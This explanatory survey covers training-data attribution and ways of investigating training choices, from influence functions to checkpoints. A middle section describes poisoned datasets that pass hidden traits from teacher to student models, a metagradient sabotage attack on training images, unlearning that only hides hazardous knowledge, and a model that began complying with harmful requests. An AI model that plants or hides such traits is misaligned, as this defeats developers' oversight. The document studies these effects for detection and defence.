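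The test requires many training runs because results vary from one retraining to the next. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies models that learn to control simulated robots, used 100 subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each subset. One evaluation therefore took 3,200 training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

Other benchmarks test whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, such as sentences that state a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a method's predictions can match the results of retraining while the method is no better at finding such sentences. Existing benchmarks differ in data, queries and tasks all at once, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. The paper therefore varies one property of the corpus at a time and finds that redundant examples make attribution worse.

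The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers decide what to train on. It concedes that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to train on next, but defends attribution because it can explain why certain data helped.

### Whether influential examples are relevant

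A training sentence that looks like a good match for a query may not have affected what the model learned. To find out which sentences did, Sindlinger and colleagues chose something for a model to learn, such as the rule that "the boy" goes with "himself" and not "herself", and identified the training sentences that display it. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

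The models evidently needed the removed sentences to answer these questions correctly, so the researchers could check whether influence functions would pick those sentences out of a sample of about five million. They scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one, and looked at the ten highest-ranked sentences for each question. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

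The table gives the best result among GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC for the models trained on the most text.

| What the model had to learn | Share of the top ten with the target property |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% |
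| Facts, from a mixed corpus of openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time and matched the best method on questions, but it did worse on everything else. An investigator should probably try keyword search first, since it takes almost no compute.

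The low percentages partly reflect a narrow definition of success. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues mention a parallel study of 15 points of grammar that supports this reading. There, removing the most influential sentences that did not display the target rule reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

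Facts were harder to trace. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked highest by K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things that a fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top sentences. The researchers attribute these fragments to their own method, which rescaled all gradients to the same length and so gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

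Facts were also hard to remove. The model trained on the mixed corpus got about 113 of the 601 facts that its data supported right, and it lost only 52 of them when the researchers filtered out the supporting sentences. Some mentions probably slipped through the filter, and a model can also predict a fact from related ones. The model trained on the filtered text got about 30 facts right that the original model got wrong. For instance, with Warsaw gone from much of the text, the model named Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

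The project took a modest 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs. But each model had only one random seed, and the largest was trained on a tiny fraction of the text used for current models. Results from bigger models are no more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

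### From documents to regions of a corpus

If scores for single documents are unreliable, averages over many documents may still be useful. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, tried this on OLMo3-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developer, Ai2, also released its training data. Without that data they could not have scored any documents. (Inferring the mixture of data from the weights alone is a separate problem.)

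The researchers sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories such as "Social Life, Q&A forum". They took up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.68 million or less than half a percent of the corpus. They used TrackStar to estimate how much each document influenced the model's answers on four tests, and averaged the results within each category. Two tests covered social science and technical knowledge, and the other two covered reasoning about everyday social situations (SocialIQA) and about science (ARC-Challenge).

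Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA's pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three tests had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. Literature and social life helped on SocialIQA, but their average influence on the other tests was negative. Those tests benefited more from documentation and technical writing. The pattern for social science knowledge was therefore more similar to the pattern for technical knowledge than to the one for social reasoning, which most people would not guess from the names.

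The most influential category for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average. It is hard to say what such documents would teach a model about people, and an extreme score in such an odd category could also come from the method used to measure influence or from how the documents were sorted. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* suggests that what the influential categories have in common is dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing, but cautions that the results don't provide a simple recipe for better social reasoning.

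Retraining a model of this size without each topic would have taken too much computation, so Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, a short round of extra training that makes a finished model worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, similarly uses unlearning to estimate the effect of leaving out a whole group of training examples.

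On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly did more damage than unlearning random ones. The evidence for this difference was weak for technical knowledge and absent for social science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents tended to do slightly more damage. The attribution scores therefore passed the test on one of four benchmarks. Even on that benchmark, making a finished model unlearn a document only approximates never having trained it on that document.

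The project used about 37,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 100 GPUs for about 15 days. Some of that went to sorting the corpus and the unlearning runs, but applying these methods to a 7-billion-weight model and a small sample of its data still took a lot of computation.

### When removing any one example changes nothing

In a study at MIT, Zheng Dai and David Gifford built image generators from many small components, each trained on a different slice of the data (MIT, *When AI art has no author*, 2026). To find out what a generator would have produced without a particular image, they switched off every component trained on it. The remaining components formed a model that the image had never influenced, so the researchers did not have to estimate its effect.

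Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on datasets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they removed one piece of training data at a time and measured the largest change that any removal caused. This maximum shrank steadily as the datasets grew, an effect they call attribution decay. For large datasets, they could often remove any single image, or every image by a given artist, without changing the output. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows one picture from a model trained on the work of 744 artists beside the versions produced when the researchers left out each artist in turn.

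Because an ensemble may behave differently from an ordinary generator, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, retraining from scratch each time they left out data, and found the same decay. It is unknown whether language models show it too.

Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. That is reasonable for individual pieces, but it doesn't show that the output is independent of the data as a whole.

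If each of the five numbers is copied 100 times, there are 500 examples and the mean is still 4. Removing a single 10 now moves the mean by only 0.012, but removing all 100 of them moves it by 1.5, as much as removing the original 10 did. The effect comes from the tens as a group, and no single one of them is its source. The interchangeable inputs a and b in the earlier circuit had the same property.

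Dai and Gifford also kept the removed share of the data constant as the datasets grew, and the decay persisted. This rules out the simplest explanation, that one image is a smaller part of a larger dataset. Redundancy could still explain the decay, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain close substitutes for the removed images. To find out which training images a picture depends on, researchers would have to remove the substitutes together, and nobody knows in advance which images those are.

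This distinction may matter legally. Gifford thinks the finding is relevant to whether a generated image is a derivative work and to how artists could be paid. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes that courts will need other ways to assess copying. A payment scheme based on removing one artist's work at a time could pay almost nothing to each of 744 artists, even though the generator could not exist without their combined work.

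### Traits spread across a dataset

Developers often train one language model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits, even from answers that seem unrelated to them. In research published by Anthropic, a student trained on sequences of numbers came to prefer owls because its teacher did. This happened only when both had started from the same base model. Searching the data for owls could not have revealed the source of the preference.

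*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested attribution methods on this kind of problem. The researchers used "poisoned" datasets, in which the teacher had a hidden preference, along with clean versions of the same answers. Because they knew which answers were poisoned, they could check whether a method found the trait and whether changing the answers it picked would remove the trait. One of their methods, GradDiff, identified the trait without being given a description of it.

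The most detailed figures come from a weak source, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model. By its account, the datasets contained 4,000 poisoned answers, and the traits were fondness for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. In one test, the student originally mentioned the subject in 63% of its answers. The researchers then replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with clean ones, using different methods to choose which to replace.

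| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mentions afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| A language model's judgement | 54% |
| *MAGIC* | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

If these figures are right, the trait was spread unevenly across the training texts, because otherwise any 1% of them would have mattered as little as the random 1% did. The texts that mattered most were also hard to recognise by reading, since the language model's choices removed much less of the trait than the gradient methods' choices did. However, the test was unusually favourable to attribution because every poisoned answer had a clean version to replace it, which developers normally don't have.

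When researchers have no clean versions of the suspicious examples to swap in, they can only drop those examples, and this often fails. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used many attribution methods to find the training examples behind broad habits of OLMo models, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing those examples and retraining had little effect on most of the habits. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* reports similar trouble with traits that Gemini models acquired from the answers they were trained on, including negative emotion and confusion about dates. The team discusses seven hypotheses for why filtering works poorly.

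A filter can correctly identify training examples that contribute to a habit and still fail to remove the habit. Suppose 1,000 examples each push a model towards a habit by 0.01, for a total of 10, and the habit appears whenever the total is above 6. Removing 399 of them lowers the total to 6.01, so the habit remains. Removing one more eliminates it, but that example is no different from the others, and removing it first would have left the habit in place. An influence function applied to the total would correctly give every example the same score of 0.01, but these scores would not single out a source because no single example is responsible for the habit.

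Replacing training examples can work better than removing them. If removing an example weakens a habit by 0.01 and adding a clean answer in its place weakens it by another 0.01, then 200 replacements have the same effect as 400 removals.

A model can learn something from data that contains no direct example of it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The model still learned to accept such phrases, apparently from related constructions. An investigator who searched the corpus for the source of that ability would find no such phrases.

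Some behaviours have a source in the training data that developers can find and remove. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) improves the search by measuring how training examples affect an internal direction, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, instead of the loss on a single query. A loss-based score can pick up examples related to any property of the query, not just the one of interest.

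Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also used the model's internals to study why OLMo 2 7B began complying with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The change appeared during a late stage of training that teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. Probes on the model's activations flagged the training examples that seemed responsible, and removing those examples before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

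## Measuring what a design choice changed

Removing training examples and retraining shows what those examples contributed. Developers can test other training choices the same way, by changing the architecture, objective, optimiser, settings or seed, training again, and comparing the models. Ordinary development is similar. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes it as guess-and-check, in which a team trains a model, evaluates it, adjusts the setup and starts again. But a team looking for a better model can change several things at once and keep whatever scores best, without learning what each change did.

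### Changing one choice and repeating the run

In a controlled retraining experiment, the investigator trains two groups of models that differ in a single choice. Each group needs several random seeds, because the seed alone changes the result.

Suppose accuracy averages 80.0% with the old setting and 80.4% with the new one. Each group has three seeds, and results within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference is

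√(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) ≈ 0.41.

The difference of 0.4 is no larger than its standard error, so random variation between seeds could easily explain it. With 13 seeds per group, the standard error falls to about 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 at the usual significance threshold, the investigator needs about 25 seeds per group, or 50 training runs to test one setting.

Using the same seeds in both groups can help. If the architecture stays the same, a shared seed gives two runs the same starting weights and order of examples, so some of the random variation cancels out when they are compared. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference halves. A new architecture usually has a different set of weights, so a shared seed no longer gives both runs the same starting point.

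The seed is a training choice, and its effect is the spread between runs that differ only in seed. If one seed in 20 produces a model with a dangerous behavior, the mean across runs may hardly change, so investigators should look at every run.

It is hard to change one design choice while holding everything else fixed. A wider layer adds weights and computation, and removing layers to compensate changes the depth. A learning rate that works well for one architecture may also work badly for another. Keeping the old rate measures the effect of changing the architecture alone, while retuning it measures the combined effect of the new architecture and a learning rate that suits it. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which architecture is better.

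Developers also make many choices at once. Ten yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and training each with three seeds would take 3,072 runs. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline needs only 11 configurations. With six seeds each, that is 66 runs, and each effect has a standard error of about 0.29 if the standard deviation is still 0.5. It is better to train 64 models with balanced random combinations, with each choice switched on in half of them, because every run then helps to estimate all ten effects. The standard error falls to about 0.13, ignoring any extra variation from choices that interact.

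Interactions between changes can still mislead. Suppose two changes have no effect alone but add 4 points together. Testing each change alone shows no effect. The random design gives each change an average effect of 2 points, and only comparing all four combinations shows that the gain requires both.

### Comparing the insides as well as the scores

A design choice can change how a network works without changing its loss, so comparing losses alone can miss its effect. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made very small networks more monosemantic, meaning that more of their neurons responded to a single feature, without increasing the loss. They did this by steering training towards a different local minimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment improves. In the more monosemantic networks, the biases, which are constants that neurons add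 to their inputs, were moderately negative. A negative bias keeps a neuron's activation at zero when its input is weak. With a bias of −0.3, an input of 0.2 produces an activation of 0, while an input of 1 produces 0.7.

An investigator can also change the objective in order to alter the internals directly. Meta AI (2020) trained image classifiers with an extra term for class selectivity, which is high when a neuron responds to one class much more than to the others. In essence, the loss becomes

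classification loss − α × class selectivity.

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α discourages them. Ablation, which switches off selective neurons in a finished network, shows only whether that network relies on them, while training with a negative α shows whether a network could have learned the task without them. Trying several values of α also makes a coincidence less likely, because a real effect should usually grow as α moves further from zero.

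Separately trained networks are hard to compare unit by unit because unit 55 in one has no particular relation to unit 55 in another. Researchers can instead compare summary measures, such as the share of interpretable units, or calculate how similar two networks' representations are overall.

Fine-tuning, which continues training from an existing model, makes the comparison easier because both versions share a starting point. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. They also applied this comparison to "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the models' test accuracy had dropped as intended.

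### The InceptionV1 case

Retraining InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, made almost every unit in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks the original model's units were harder to interpret because architectural problems made the later layers "overflow".

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern architecture that reaches the 99–100% level. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in having residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as well as larger filters and a different method of keeping activations in a steady range. The 99–100% figure is for a package of improvements, so it doesn't identify which of them mattered. An investigator could test this by adding each improvement alone to the original network, then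 removing each one alone from the improved network. Both tests are needed because two improvements might be interchangeable, in which case removing either one alone might change little.

The inspection methods also changed between the two studies. According to 高, the newer visualisations keep the optimiser close to the paths that real images' activations follow, and researchers now look at what makes a unit strongly negative as well as strongly positive. These tools alone made the original network considerably more readable. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy.

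| | Older tools | Newer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original architecture | Almost none of the last layer readable | More readable, but deep layers still messy |
| Improved architecture | – | 99–100% of the last layer readable |

The headline comparison changes both the architecture and the tools, so it combines their effects. The right-hand column of the table is a fair test of the architecture because it uses the newer tools throughout. If 40% of the original last layer were readable with the newer tools, the architecture would account for about 60 percentage points and the tools for most of the rest. The messy layers in the retrained original are good evidence that the architecture had some effect, but the size of that effect depends on the top-right cell, which is the newer tools' result on the original.

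Whether a unit is "readable" is also a human judgement, and a judge who expects the new network to be readable may rate its units generously. A stricter experiment would mix units from both networks and hide from the judge which network each came from.

Cammarata also tested network size by training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The versions were broadly readable at every size, though units in smaller ones covered coarser categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were still readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two covered various round shapes.

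Layer 3b has no residual connection, so information couldn't bypass the bottleneck. Because the experiment changed only the layer's width, its result is easier to interpret than the result of changing several parts of the architecture at once. If networks pack unrelated features together whenever they run out of units, this layer should have done so. But superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and simple curves are common in photographs. Narrowing a late layer, which represents thousands of rarer things, would be a more demanding test.

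### Comparing two procedures by the data they rely on

Most retraining experiments measure something the investigator has already thought of. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) searches for differences between two training procedures without a prior guess about what they are. It relies on the premise that models using different features should also depend on different training examples.

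For each test image x, the researchers fit a simple formula called a datamodel:

f(x, S) ≈ θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ.

Here f(x, S) is the result on x after training on a subset S of the data, and sᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers train many models on random halves of the data, record each model's result on x, and find the values of θ that best predict those results. A large θᵢ means the procedure relies on example i when it classifies x. Influence functions estimate something similar from one finished model, whereas datamodels are fitted to the results of actual retraining.

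The two procedures, A and B, each have their own list of θ values for the same image. The researchers rescale both lists to length 1 and subtract from A's list whatever it shares with B's:

r = θA − (θA · θB) θB.

Suppose the test image shows a salamander and there are three training examples: a similar salamander, a photograph with yellow spots, and a photograph of wet rock. Procedure A's list is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The overlap θA · θB is 0.64, so r is about (0.29, 0.60, −0.38). The training salamander's entry falls from 0.8 to 0.29 because it matters equally to both procedures. The largest entry is for the photograph with yellow spots, which only A relies on.

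Next, principal component analysis finds the patterns that recur in these leftovers across the test set. The researchers look at the test images that best fit a pattern, guess what feature they share, and add that feature to other images. If the guess is right, adding it should affect one procedure's models much more than the other's. The table shows the average change in a model's confidence in a label.

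| Training choice | Added to the images | Label | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% with augmentation, +2% without |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Landbird | A fall with pre-training, +12% without |
| Noise in gradient descent | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% with low noise, +9% with high noise |
| Noise in gradient descent | Two rectangles | Truck | +7% with low noise, +2% with high noise |

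Data augmentation, which here means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. It also made models more likely to mistake yellow dots for a salamander, a side effect that average accuracy alone would not reveal. Pre-training removed the reliance on yellow but introduced a weaker reliance on human faces in the background, which raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4%.

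Shah and colleagues averaged these effects over 500 models per procedure, so seed noise is a minor concern. But each comparison changed more than one setting. The high-noise models had a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, while the low-noise models had a rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. The high rate also decreased during training, while the low one stayed constant. The results therefore don't show what the learning rate did by itself. The pre-trained models and those trained from scratch also used different learning rates.

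The method can find differences that predictions don't reveal, since the researchers found similar patterns when they used only images on which both procedures gave the same answer. But they trained between 50,000 and 120,000 models per procedure to fit the datamodels. A tenth as many gave similar results, but that is still far too many for a large language model. The method also can't compare two ways of filtering data, because both procedures must use the same training set for θᵢ to refer to the same example in each. It shows which features models rely on but doesn't trace the connections that use them.

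### Differentiating through the training run

A metagradient can estimate the effects of thousands of settings without a separate retraining for each. The previous section used metagradients for the importance of training examples, but the same calculation works for any setting that can vary continuously. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write the whole process as one function,

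f(z) = φ(A(z)),

where z lists the settings, A trains a model with them, and φ measures something about the finished model, such as its loss on new data. The metagradient is the gradient of f with respect to z.

Training is a sequence of steps. If s_t is the state of the model before step t, the next state is s_(t+1) = h_t(s_t, z), and the chain rule gives

metagradient = sum over all steps of (∂φ/∂s_(t+1)) × (∂h_t/∂z).

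The second factor is how much the setting changes one training step. The first is how much that change still matters at the end.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, that starts at 0 and should reach 4. Each step moves w by the learning rate times (4 − w). With a rate of 0.5, two steps take w from 0 to 2 and then to 3, where the loss, ½(w − 4)², is 0.5 and its slope with respect to w is −1. The metagradient for each step's rate is the slope of this final loss with respect to that rate. Raising the second rate slightly moves w by twice the change in the rate, so its metagradient is −1 × 2 = −2. Raising the first rate moves w by four times the change, but the second step halves that effect, so its metagradient is −1 × 0.5 × 4, also −2. The predicted loss after raising either rate by 0.1 is therefore 0.30, and the actual loss is 0.32.

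The metagradient calculation goes through training backwards, and storing every state of a large model would take too much memory. An algorithm called REPLAY stores a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. It needs storage for roughly k·logₖ(T) states and the equivalent of 1 + logₖ(T) training runs, where T is the number of steps and the investigator chooses k. For 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 stored states and three runs. Differentiating through the gradient steps adds further computation. The reruns must match the original exactly, so the algorithm fixes the order of the data and all other randomness. A metagradient therefore describes training with one random seed, and the investigator has to repeat the calculation with other seeds to learn whether the effect is general.

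In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues started with a constant learning rate and used the metagradient to adjust it at different points in training. After 50 adjustments, the schedule worked as well as the best of more than 1,000 schedules tried in a conventional search. The method saves less time than this comparison implies, because a team can run a thousand trials in parallel but must make the 50 adjustments in order. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method to tune a handful of well-studied settings and think it is more promising for tuning very many, such as a separate learning rate for each layer.

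Metagradients computed through standard training are often infinite or useless. A tiny change in a setting can send training down a different path, so the final loss is a jagged function of the setting. For example, suppose the final loss is f(z) = −z + 0.01·sin(1000z), where z is the setting. Raising z from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by about 1, but a ripple only 0.01 high makes the slope at 0 equal to +9, so even an exact metagradient there would have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of that change.

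Engstrom and colleagues deal with this by changing the training procedure until its results vary smoothly. For a small image network, they moved the normalisation layers in front of the activation functions, replaced operations that take a maximum with ones that take an average, and divided the network's final output by 10. These changes reduce accuracy only a little, but the metagradient then describes a slightly different procedure from the one a developer would normally use.

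In one sabotage experiment, researchers used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the training images to make the resulting model as inaccurate as possible. Accuracy fell by about 14 points under the smooth training procedure and by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, under a standard one. Most of the effect therefore carried over from the smooth procedure to the standard one, but the intervention was deliberately strong, and the effect of a subtler one might not carry over.

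Discrete choices are harder to handle because they have no intermediate values to differentiate. A developer can sometimes create these values, for example by making a layer output a mixture of two activation functions, with z = 0 for the first and z = 1 for the second. The metagradient at 0 then shows the effect of mixing in a little of the second function. If the mixture changes the loss by −z + 3z², the slope at 0 is −1, which suggests that switching would help, but a complete switch raises the loss by 2. Other choices, such as which of two random seeds to use, can't be mixed in a meaningful way. For discrete choices, the metagradient can at most suggest what to try, and the developer has to retrain the model to measure the effect.

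### From small runs to large ones

Retraining a leading language model 50 times to test one setting is impractical, so developers experiment on small models and hope the results carry over to large ones, which they sometimes don't. In the made-up example below, both designs improve as models grow, but design B performs better at small sizes and levels off at worse performance than design A.

| Relative model size | Loss of A | Loss of B |
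|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.35 |

At the smallest size, B is clearly better, so running more seeds there would only make the investigator more confident in the wrong choice. Testing a second, larger size gives some warning, because B's advantage has disappeared at that size. The trend between sizes is therefore more informative than a very precise result at one size.

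This kind of extrapolation works fairly well for overall loss. Goodfire treats scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computation, as the main exception to the rule that developers can't predict the effects of their choices. For example, Guide Labs' concept module reduced performance slightly, and the drop did not grow with scale, so it is reasonable to expect a small drop somewhat beyond the tested range.

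Internal properties are harder to extrapolate. For example, inneratom-ai counted the neurons that open models need per token. If we took the share of neurons needed in the smallest Gemma 3 model and applied it to the largest, we would overestimate the number needed by about 75%. Assuming that the number stays the same would give a far worse underestimate.

A rule fitted to one model family doesn't work for another. Judging by the smallest and largest model in each family, multiplying the number of weights by ten multiplies the number of neurons needed by about 4.5 in Gemma 3, 3.7 in Qwen3 and 2.7 in OLMo, but by less than 2 in Granite. Some of this may reflect training rather than size, since developers often train larger models on more data. Measurements of finished models are also weaker evidence than a forecast. A proper test would use small runs to predict what a particular choice will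 do inside a large model, record the prediction, and then train the large model with and without that choice.

Cammarata's networks stayed legible over a 300-fold range of sizes, which is encouraging for that architecture and for images. The result is little evidence of whether the same architectural changes would have a similar effect in a language model, where residual connections are already standard.

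### Records of what developers did and why

All these experiments measure the effects of a design choice. Finding out why developers made that choice requires records from the time. The most basic record is a log of each run with its code version, settings, seed, data version and results. Without that log, another team can't repeat the run or be sure that only one thing changed between runs.

For data choices, the log must include the processing done before training. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi et al., 2026) presents a tool that takes a bad prediction and uses influence functions or a similar method to find the training examples that contributed most to it. The tool then traces those examples back through a graph of every processing step that produced them, down to single values in a table. Suppose a model refuses loans to people with no recorded age. The influential examples might all have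 an age of 0, and the graph might lead to a line of code that fills every blank with a zero. A developer can correct that line and check whether the prediction changes.

The first step is the least reliable, because influence estimates often pick the wrong examples in large models, and even a complete history of an irrelevant example doesn't help explain the model's behavior. The graph also shows what the code did to the data but not why anyone wrote it that way. Filling blanks with zeros could have been a deliberate choice, a default setting or a mistake.

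To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them. Engstrom and colleagues observe that developers typically search a small set of standard options. If a log shows that a team tried four learning rates and kept the best, the investigator has a reason for the choice. If the team tried only one, it may have copied the value from an earlier project, and any reason someone offers two years later could be an honest but mistaken reconstruction.

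The rejected alternatives also affect how much to believe the measured benefit. Suppose a team tries 12 equally good settings, with one seed each and the same standard deviation of 0.5 points as before. The best of the 12 will beat the true average by about 0.8 points through luck. If the team keeps only the winning run, its records will show a sizeable improvement and a sensible reason for the choice, although the setting made no difference. The team could discover the mistake by checking the 11 losing runs or by retraining the winner with new seeds, which would remove most of its advantage.

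## What checkpoints and final weights reveal about training

Developers often release a model without any record of how they trained it, so an investigator may have only the final weights, or sometimes checkpoints as well. Both contain evidence about training, but very different runs can end with the same weights, as they did for network B.

### Different histories, same weights

Suppose a model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and trains on a single example, with input (1, 1) and target 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example perfectly. If the loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², its derivative with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 1, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step.

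| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 |

Someone who sees only the final weights (0.5, 0.5) can't tell whether training started at (0, 0) or (0.3, 0.3). They can tell how far apart the two weights were at the start, because training never changes that gap. It is 0 in the first two runs and 0.6 in the third. The third run fits the training example as well as the others but gives a different answer on the new input (1, 0).

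The training data is ambiguous too. An example with input (2, 2) and target 2 would have led to the same final weights.

A single early checkpoint would distinguish these runs. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves weights that start at (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) and weights that start at (0.3, 0.3) to (0.34, 0.34). If the example had been (2, 2) with target 2, the first step from (0, 0) would have ended at (0.4, 0.4).

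### Following features through training

Some developers publish checkpoints so that others can study training. Each run of Pythia, a family of open language models, has 154 checkpoints. They are close together at the start and then 1,000 steps apart until training ends at step 143,000. An investigator can test each checkpoint for a behaviour and for the features that might produce it.

Training a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint separately would give a different dictionary each time, with no reliable way to match the features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

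f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + b) and x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Here x_c is the list of activations that checkpoint c produces on a text, and x̂_c is its reconstruction. The feature strengths f are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix D_c of feature directions. A feature's direction can therefore change during training, or have a length of zero at a checkpoint that lacks the feature.

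In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how Pythia-1B learned subject–verb agreement. The model's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, then rescaled each feature's three effects to add up to 1.

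| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and fragments, and later more on features for grammatical categories. Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but the features the model used kept changing. Tests of behaviour alone would have missed this change.

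The choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusion. Without the middle checkpoint, the "woman" feature would have seemed important throughout. The numbers are also relative, so a feature with a high share at one checkpoint may still have had only a small effect there. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and labelled the features by hand.

They also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Early in training it had separate features for different languages, and some of these later merged. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, its accuracy on agreement stayed about the same, but languages written in the Latin alphabet came to share more of their most important features. The features Hindi shared with the others were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

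In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) report that most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones formed later. Before that point, the model seemed mainly to be learning simple statistics of the text.

Checkpoints can also show why a unit responds to things that look unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but the middle stage connects the other two. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most apparent polysemanticity. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least interpretable units, they too seemed to start responding to related things.

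These are selected cases, and the order of events doesn't show that "diy" was a necessary step. An investigator could test this by removing "diy" from the training text and checking whether the neuron still comes to detect the full phrase.

### When behaviour lags behind

A model may represent something internally before its answers reflect it. One reason is that the output of a language model depends on a final matrix, the readout, which is itself still learning. The score for a token is

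logit = h · w,

where h is the list of final activations and w is the token's row in the readout. Suppose the second number in h is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If the rows for "are" and "is" differ only in their first number, this information can't affect the choice of verb. Once training makes the rows differ in their second number as well, the model can start choosing correctly without any change in h.

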